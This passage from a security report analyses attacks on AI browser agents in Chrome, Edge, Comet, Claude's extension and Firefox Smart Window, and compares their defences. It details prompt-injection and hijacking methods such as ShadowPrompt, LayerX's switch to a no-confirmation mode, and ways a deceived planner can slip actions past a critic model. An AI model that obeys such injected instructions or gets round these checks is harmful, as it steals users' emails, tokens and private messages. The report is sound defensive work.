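|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control the AI agent | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read local files | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Take screenshots | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Use the camera and microphone | Yes | No | No | No | No |
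| Read the browsing history | No | Yes | No | No | No |

The method was much the same for every browser, so the differences mostly reflect what each company had connected to its assistant. The researchers considered Comet the worst case because Perplexity had designed the whole browser around its agent. The "No" entries for Edge, Opera Neon and Claude are only somewhat reassuring, because an attacker who controls an agent can have it open and read the user's accounts without taking a screenshot.

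The evidence for these attacks is weaker than for the Chrome one. The findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude have no CVE numbers and rest on Forever Security's own account. The company says it received bug bounties for all of them, from $600 for Claude to $7,000 for Comet, which would mean the vendors accepted the reports.

Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw on 2 July. The official record, reproduced in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-55945* (2026), scores the flaw 4.2 out of 10 and describes it as a local information leak caused by a race condition, an error in which the result depends on the timing of two operations. It rates the attack as highly complex and the effect on confidentiality as low. This mild assessment is hard to reconcile with full control of an agent that can use the user's accounts. The score may reflect how difficult the attack was, or Microsoft may have judged the agent's powers to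 be narrower than Forever Security did.

### A website that could give Claude orders

An attacker may not need an extension to get into the trusted page. Varonis' *Deep Dive into Architectural Vulnerabilities in Agentic LLM Browsers*, last updated in April 2026, examined Comet, Atlas, Copilot in Edge and Brave Leo. It warns that cross-site scripting, which might once have let an attacker steal a cookie, can now let them control the whole agent.

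Koi Security demonstrated an attack it called ShadowPrompt on Anthropic's Chrome extension, which had more than 3 million users. The attack let any website send Claude a prompt as though the user had typed it. The user only had to visit the site with the extension installed.

The attack exploited two mistakes. The first was in the extension, which accepted messages from web pages on Anthropic's site. One kind of message, meant for a demonstration shown to new users, contained a prompt that the extension passed directly to Claude. The extension should have accepted this message only from claude.ai, but accepted it from any address ending in ".claude.ai".

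One such address, a-cdn.claude.ai, hosted CAPTCHA software from another company, Arkose Labs. The current version seemed sound, but its web address included a version number. Oren Yomtov of Koi tried lower numbers until he found an old version that was still online and contained the second mistake. That version accepted text from any website and displayed it as HTML, so a script in the text would run.

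An attacker's page could load the old CAPTCHA in an invisible frame and send it a script. The script would then run at an address the extension trusted and send Claude a prompt from there. In Koi's demonstration, the prompt led Claude to steal a token that gave lasting access to the victim's Gmail, Google Drive and contacts.

The code in Chrome's panel could use the assistant's powers directly, but this script needed Claude to carry out its request, which Claude could in principle have refused. But training a model to distrust web pages is little help against a prompt that arrives as the user's own message, as ERNW's attack through Firefox page titles also showed.

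Koi reported the flaw on 26 December 2025, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. On 15 January 2026, Anthropic released a version of the extension that accepted these messages only from exactly `https://claude.ai`. This protected anyone with the new version from the attack, but people with older versions remained at risk until Arkose Labs fixed the CAPTCHA on 19 February. Koi's findings became public in March (The Hacker News, 2026).

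A second flaw in the same extension became public in May. CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension* reports that "any" other extension could hijack Claude. LayerX, which found the flaw, used a test extension that requested no permissions. Anthropic released a patch on 6 May that made Claude ask before taking sensitive actions. LayerX got around it within three hours by switching Claude to a mode that lets it act without asking.

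The attacks needed very different levels of access:

| Attack | What the attacker needed | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's panel in Chrome | An extension that could alter web traffic | Files, screenshots, camera and microphone |
| BragJack in Edge | An extension that could alter web pages and traffic | Control of the agent |
| ShadowPrompt | A website | Control of Claude's extension |
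| LayerX's attack on Claude | An extension with no permissions | Control of Claude's extension |

The permissions a user approves for an extension are therefore a poor guide to the harm it could do alongside an AI assistant. LayerX's test extension could do almost nothing by itself, but Claude's extension had permission for every site and would act on the test extension's behalf. Claude was the confused deputy in this attack, even though no web page had deceived it.

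### How realistic is a malicious extension?

The Chrome attack required the user to have a malicious extension installed, which is a real obstacle. Unit 42 points out that attackers have placed a growing number of malicious extensions in official stores in recent years. Stores often remove them quickly, but many people can install them first. Attackers have also bought or hijacked legitimate extensions and sent a malicious update to everyone who had installed them when they were safe.

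Attackers also use fake AI assistants to lure users. Kahllon's *AiFrame* report for LayerX describes a coordinated group of Chrome extensions that posed as assistants for summarising, chatting, writing and handling Gmail. The attacks above were researchers' demonstrations, but this was a real campaign that targeted 260,000 users.

These extensions supplied their own assistant panels, so they didn't need to break into another company's. Each one displayed a page from the operator's server and gave that page access to sensitive browser functions. Because most of the assistant was on the server, the operator could change what it did after installation without submitting a new version to the store. Google requires that reviewers be able to understand an extension from its submitted code, a rule meant to prevent this kind of change.

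Microsoft studied another set of imitation assistants, which worked in both Chrome and Edge and collected browsing data on a large scale. The attackers had examined legitimate AI extensions and copied their branding and permission requests. Neither Kahllon nor Microsoft links these extensions to a flaw in a built-in panel such as Gemini's, but Microsoft found that browser agents had sometimes downloaded the fake assistants without the user's explicit approval.

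## Limits that hold after the model is deceived

Browser makers defend against hostile pages by trying to make the model harder to deceive and by writing ordinary code that blocks certain actions even if the model requests them. If a page deceives the model, only the code still protects the user, and only against the actions it blocks.

### Defences inside the model

Firefox and Chrome both mark web content so the model can distinguish it from the user's request, a technique called spotlighting. In Smart Window, Firefox puts a page's title in quotation marks followed by "(Untrusted webpage data)", and Mozilla has added instructions to its prompts on how to treat such text. Chrome tells Gemini to strongly prefer user and system instructions to anything on the page, according to Parker (2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). Google has also trained Gemini on known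 attacks.

Chrome also runs a classifier that checks every page the agent sees while the main model is working. If the classifier flags a page as a deliberate attempt to misdirect the model, Chrome blocks actions based on that page's content. Parker acknowledges that the classifier cannot catch everything. It may also do little to protect a plain summary, because blocking actions does not stop the model from writing a false sentence.

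Google uses an automated system to build hostile test sites and measure how often attacks succeed. The system starts from attacks that security researchers wrote and uses language models to produce variations. It prioritises attacks placed in user-written content or advertisements, and attacks that could do lasting harm, such as by making payments or stealing login details. Parker gives no success rates.

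A low rate would be good news but not a guarantee, because an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This gives:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 64 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 27% | 92% |
| 1% | 10% | 47% | 99% |
| 4% | 34% | 93% | Almost 100% |

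Real attempts are not independent. A model that resists one wording may resist similar ones, which makes the formula too pessimistic. But an attacker who learns from each failure, like the one in *BrowseSafe++*, can succeed more often than the formula predicts. On a popular page, each reader's summary is another attempt. At a 1% success rate, 10,000 summaries would produce about 100 successful attacks.

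### Two flags in Firefox's Smart Window

Smart Window began reaching users in the United States and Canada with Firefox 150. Mozilla's *Is Smart Window safe and private* describes its protections in general terms. In one of them, Firefox labels the state of a conversation to determine when to restrict the assistant's actions. The source code shows how this works.

The labels, called taint flags, record whether a conversation has held private data or untrusted input. Each conversation has one flag for each, and both are off at the start. In Mozilla's code, once Firefox turns a flag on, nothing later in the conversation can turn it off. Firefox saves the flags with the conversation, so closing and reopening it does not clear them.

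As of April 2026, the assistant had five tools. The flags restricted only one of them, according to Mozilla:

| Tool | Flags it turns on | What Firefox blocks once both flags are on |
|---|---|---|
| List open tabs (up to 15) | Private data | Nothing |
| Search browsing history (up to 15 results) | Private data | Nothing |
| Read a page | Both | Pages that are not open in a tab, unless their address is exempt |
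| Search the web | Both | Nothing |
| Retrieve saved memories | Private data | Nothing |

Listing tabs, searching the history and reading a page that is already open send nothing to an outside server. Fetching a new page sends a request to one, and a deceived model could hide private text in the page's address. Firefox therefore lets the model keep reading local information but stops it from requesting new addresses.

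Reading any page, even a public news article, turns on both flags. Mozilla treats the text as untrusted because anyone could have written it, and as private because Firefox loads pages with the user's cookies. A user who asks for a summary of an article and then asks the assistant to read a report it links to will get a refusal, unless they open the report in a tab or mention it in their message. This makes the assistant less useful, since following up a source is an ordinary request.

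The block exempts addresses that the user mentions. In the April code, Mozilla also exempted every address returned by a history search, although a comment beside the page-reading tool lists only open tabs and mentioned pages. This exemption is fairly safe, because the model cannot write a secret into an address that already exists. In theory, an attacker who runs several pages in the user's history could still learn something from which ones the model opens.

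Web search is a larger gap. Mozilla allowed it in every conversation because it assumed the search provider was trustworthy. But Trail of Bits showed that even a trustworthy provider can leak data, by sending stolen text to a site owner through Google's search statistics. Firefox reduced this risk by allowing only one search per message. For the first message in a conversation, it also searched for exactly what the user had typed, so a deceived model could choose the search terms only from the second message on.

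### Short text and old conversations

Page titles and saved memories set the private-data flag but not the untrusted-input flag. Firefox cuts them to 100 characters, and Mozilla considers an attack unlikely at that length. In a code comment still present on 3 December 2026, Mozilla explains that it made this exception because conversations use titles so often, and acknowledges that shortening a title limits prompt injection without ruling it out.

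In an early bug report, *get_page_content tool should not be able to make arbitrary requests*, gregtatum describes a page whose title contained an instruction to fetch an article from another site. When the user sent a one-character message, Smart Window loaded the article. The 100-character limit would have cut off that title before the address, but a shorter instruction with a short address would fit. Mozilla closed the report without banning such requests and relied on the flags to limit them.

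In a March 2026 copy of Mozilla's code, only reading a page turned on the flags, so a conversation could contain search results or browsing history without the code recording it. By April, every tool turned on at least one flag.

When a user reopens a conversation saved before Firefox began storing flags, Firefox starts with both flags off, according to Mozilla, even if the conversation already contains an email and a hostile page. The flags come back on only after further activity. In the April code, Firefox updated them after each tool had finished, which was too late to stop the first new page request, and one request is enough to send out a login code. The problem affects only these older conversations, and users can avoid it by starting a new one.

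### The list of approved addresses

Firefox also has a stricter rule, "block-unseen-links", which lets the assistant read a page only if its address is on an approved list, whether or not the flags are on. Mozilla builds the list from the current tab and any tabs the user has mentioned.

In a copy from December 2025, Firefox kept a separate list of up to 1,000 approved addresses for each tab, and each address expired after 30 minutes. A page can declare a preferred address for itself in its metadata. A hostile site could easily use this to approve an address on another site, so Mozilla checks that both addresses belong to the same site.

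According to Mozilla's *Security Policy Authorship Guide*, the rules come with Firefox and a website cannot replace them. If several rules apply to an action, a single refusal blocks it. Mozilla also designed the checks to block the action if an error occurs.

However, a rule protects users only if Firefox checks it before acting. According to Mozilla's guide, Firefox does this whenever the assistant tries to use a tool. In the April copies, neither the code that ran the tools nor the tools' own code called the check. Page reads therefore seem to have depended on the flags alone, which fits how Mozilla handled gregtatum's report.

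Firefox also sends the list to the part of the browser that displays the conversation, which checks the links in the assistant's answers against it. According to Mozilla, a preference, which is an internal Firefox setting, can allow links to appear without this check. In March 2026, the same preference could also switch off the flags' restriction on reading pages. By April, the page-reading code no longer used the preference.

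A separate preference, `browser.ml.security.enabled`, can be switched off to disable the address rules. Mozilla intends this for development and emergencies and says the preference should stay on in production. According to Mozilla, the preference was still in the code in August 2026. A web page could not have disabled the rules this way by deceiving the assistant, because none of the five tools could change preferences.

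### Smart Window's newer tools

In July 2026, Mozilla replaced the assistant's search tool, and the new one reached ordinary users in version 153, according to bjohns in *search_the_web tool swap forces tool calls into content*. The new tool usually answers the question in the conversation instead of opening a results page in the user's default search engine, as the earlier one did.

The August code sends a query to the search company Exa, turns on both flags, and starts a separate model conversation to write the answer. That model can read up to three of the result pages. It has to request them by labels such as "result_1", which Mozilla's code converts into addresses. Mozilla chose labels because models often miscopy long addresses, but the labels also prevent a hostile result page from making this model request an address containing private text, because the model has no way to specify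 one.

Firefox puts the result pages on a list for anonymous fetching, so the assistant sees what a logged-out visitor would see. Mozilla's tests check that an anonymous request includes no cookies, login details or information about the referring page. They also check that the loaded page cannot submit forms or start downloads, and that Firefox does not add it to the browsing history.

The search query can still carry data out, because the assistant may rewrite it and the search function sends it to Exa without first checking the flags. Whether anyone besides Exa could see the text depends on what Exa shares with the sites in its results.

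A Mozilla listing shows that by 3 December 2026 the code also included modules for managing tabs, monitoring pages and filling in forms. Form filling matters most here because it can copy text from one site into another, and the April tools could not type into a page. The user picks which tabs the form filler may use, and the code includes a review stage. The April list of restrictions was written for five tools, so it is not a reliable guide to these additions.

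### Chrome's readable and writable origins

Google's design for Chrome starts from the user's task. In December 2025, Parker described a system in which one model plans the agent's actions and a separate gating function decides which origins are relevant. The gating function receives no untrusted web content, so a page cannot address it directly. It sorts the relevant origins into two sets:

- **Read-only origins**, whose content Chrome may pass to the model
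- **Read-writable origins**, where the agent may also click and type

Suppose a user asks Gemini to collect ingredients from a recipe site and add them to a basket at an online shop. The agent needs to read the recipe site and write to the shop. If an attacker leaves a comment on the recipe telling the agent to open the user's email, the request should fail because email has nothing to do with the task. An instruction to send the shopping list to the attacker's site should also fail, because the agent may send data only to writable origins.

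The same rule applies inside a page. Chrome withholds from the model any frame whose origin is not in the readable set, so an irrelevant advertisement cannot inject instructions into the prompt or have its own content leaked. This restores much of the separation that the same-origin policy provides between documents. The browser enforces the rule by not sending the text, so wording on the page cannot override it.

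Parker explains that Google's first version tracked only the read-writable set, because Google wanted to see how the restrictions affected real tasks before tightening them. Chrome could therefore limit where the agent acted, but had no separate list limiting what it read. This is consistent with Roesner and Kohlbrenner's finding from early 2026 that Gemini in Chrome could read a cross-origin frame.

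Before the model goes to an origin outside the set, Chrome also checks whether that origin is relevant. It runs the same check when a page redirects the browser by itself, which should help against the trick in Comet's audit, where an attacker's address forwarded the assistant to Gmail. If the model writes an address, ordinary code checks that the address is already publicly known, because an invented one might contain private data. OpenAI uses a similar test for links that ChatGPT opens automatically.

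Anthropic's tool for letting Claude fetch web pages accepts an address only if it has already appeared in certain places, such as the user's message or earlier search results. Claude therefore can't use the tool to fetch an address it has made up, a restriction Willison (2025) considers the tool's strongest protection against data theft. He also points out that the tool accepts any address in the user's message, where many applications, like Firefox's chatbot sidebar, paste untrusted text.

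### A critic that cannot see the page

Chrome's other main safeguard is a second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic. The planning model has to read web pages, so a malicious page can deceive it. After the planner proposes an action, the critic checks whether the action serves the user's goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action, not the page's unfiltered content. If the critic rejects the action, the planner receives feedback and can try again, or return control to the user after repeated failures.

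Using a separate critic is a clear improvement over having the planner check its own work. Hostile text that misled the planner does not automatically reach the critic, and approving or rejecting one action is simpler than planning a whole task.

But the critic still depends on information from a model that may have been deceived. Under Chromium's pessimistic assumption about hostile input, the attacker also controls the action the planner proposes and can try to make it look reasonable. Parker claims only that the web cannot poison the critic "directly". The critic's limited view can also hide the problem, because "Post the reply" may match the user's request even if the reply contains a line from a private email. How often the critic would detect this depends on how much of the reply it receives and how well it evaluates that text.

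The origin sets have a similar weakness, because the gating function can misjudge which origins are relevant. Once it has decided, ordinary browser code can enforce the result, whereas the critic has to make a new judgement for every action. Google treats both as security boundaries and pays researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating serious breaches.

### Zero, one or several origins

Trail of Bits proposes a simpler rule that does not require anyone to judge relevance. The browser keeps a list of the origins whose content has entered the conversation, and the length of the list determines which requests the assistant may make:

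| Origins in the conversation | Requests allowed |
|---|---|
| None | Any |
| One | Only to that origin |
| Several | None |

Each attached file counts as a separate origin. When text from several origins is present, nobody can tell which one influenced the model, so the rule blocks every request. Web search draws on many sites and can send data out, so the assistant may use it only before any page or file is in the conversation.

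The rule is easy for browser code to enforce, and it would have stopped the attack in which Comet read a login code in Gmail and posted it on Reddit. It would also block much legitimate work. An assistant that had read product pages from two shops could not open a third. The recipe task would fail too, because the agent could not send anything to the shop after reading the recipe. Chrome's design allows both tasks, but it relies on a judgement about which origins belong together.

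The rule barely limits a summariser, because condensing a page that is already open requires no further requests to websites, even if the page contains text from several origins. It becomes limiting only when developers add tools to the product for other purposes.

Trail of Bits also suggests measures that browser makers could adopt sooner. One is to run the assistant's tools in a separate browser instance without the user's cookies or history, much as Firefox now does for search results. This prevents the assistant from reading logged-in accounts, but also removes much of the reason for having an agent in the browser. Another is to replace broad tools with narrow ones, such as one that works only with Gmail. That could require dozens of tools and would make the assistant worse at handling unfamiliar sites.

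### One hostile comment under three sets of rules

The differences are easier to see in a single example. Suppose a user is logged in to a forum and asks for a summary of one of its threads, with webmail open in another tab. A stranger's comment tells the assistant to find the user's latest email and a private message on the forum, and to send both to the stranger. Assume that the model obeys completely. The table applies each set of rules to what happens next:

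| What the model tries | Smart Window, April 2026 | Chrome's full design, December 2025 | Trail of Bits' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the open webmail tab | Allowed | Blocked, if the gating function judges webmail irrelevant and the user has not shared the tab | Needs no new request, but adds a second origin |
| Send the email to the stranger's site in a web address | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
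| Open a forum address that contains the private message | Blocked | Blocked, because the address is not publicly known | Allowed if the forum is the only origin |
| Post the private message in the thread | Impossible, because the assistant has no tool for posting | Blocked, unless the forum is writable and the other checks fail | Allowed if the forum is the only origin |
| Search the web for the private message | Blocked for the first message, allowed later | Depends on the check for non-web tools | Blocked |
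| Put a false statement in the summary | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

All three stop the most obvious theft, where the model sends the email straight to an unfamiliar site. They differ most over leaks back to the page being summarised. The private message and the public thread have the same origin, so Trail of Bits' rule allows the model to copy text from the message to the thread, where the stranger can read it. If the model had also read the webmail tab, the conversation would contain two origins and the rule would block the post, so the attack is more likely to work if the stranger doesn't also ask for the email.

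The same-origin policy has always had this limitation, because it separates websites rather than the people who use them. One of the researchers' attacks, which steals messages through Instagram's chat, would still work under their rule.

Smart Window's block catches the version with a forum address because it compares whole addresses, not just origins. Adding a secret to the end of an address on the same forum makes a new address, so Firefox blocks it. In April, the assistant also had no way to post. If a later tool let it post, the block on page reads would not cover that tool.

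Chrome's separate readable and writable sets protect well against this attack. A summary requires only read access, so the gating function can leave the forum out of the writable set, even in the first version. The protection weakens if the user also asks for a reply, because the forum must then be writable and posting is part of what the user requested. Wang and colleagues found frequent leaks in tasks of this kind, and Chrome would have to rely on the critic or the user to notice anything wrong in the reply.

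### What a confirmation can catch

Chrome asks the user to confirm some actions, but the confirmations Parker describes vary in strength. Before the agent visits a banking or medical site, ordinary code checks the address against a list of sensitive sites. Chrome also asks before signing in with Google Password Manager, and the model has no direct access to the saved passwords. For purchases, messages and other important actions, the agent "will try to pause". This depends on recognising that the action is important, and Google says it is still working on unclear cases.

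Confirmation prompts should work better for summaries than for most tasks. A user who asked only for a summary has no reason to expect a prompt to approve sending a message, so the prompt itself is a warning, whereas a user who asked the agent to answer their email expects such prompts and may approve them out of habit. Chrome also shows a log of the agent's steps and lets the user stop it at any time, but this helps only if the user is watching.

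An attacker must also be unable to change the setting that requires confirmation. LayerX showed why when it switched off the confirmations in Anthropic's extension.

Trail of Bits considered a related idea, in which the assistant shows the user the exact text of a page or file before passing it to the model, so that the user can spot hidden instructions. The researchers expect people to accept long documents without reading them, which would make the check "security theater", but they think it could work for short content. Forum replies are usually short, so if the confirmation displayed the whole reply, rather than only asking whether to post it, the user would have a fair chance of noticing their own private message in it.
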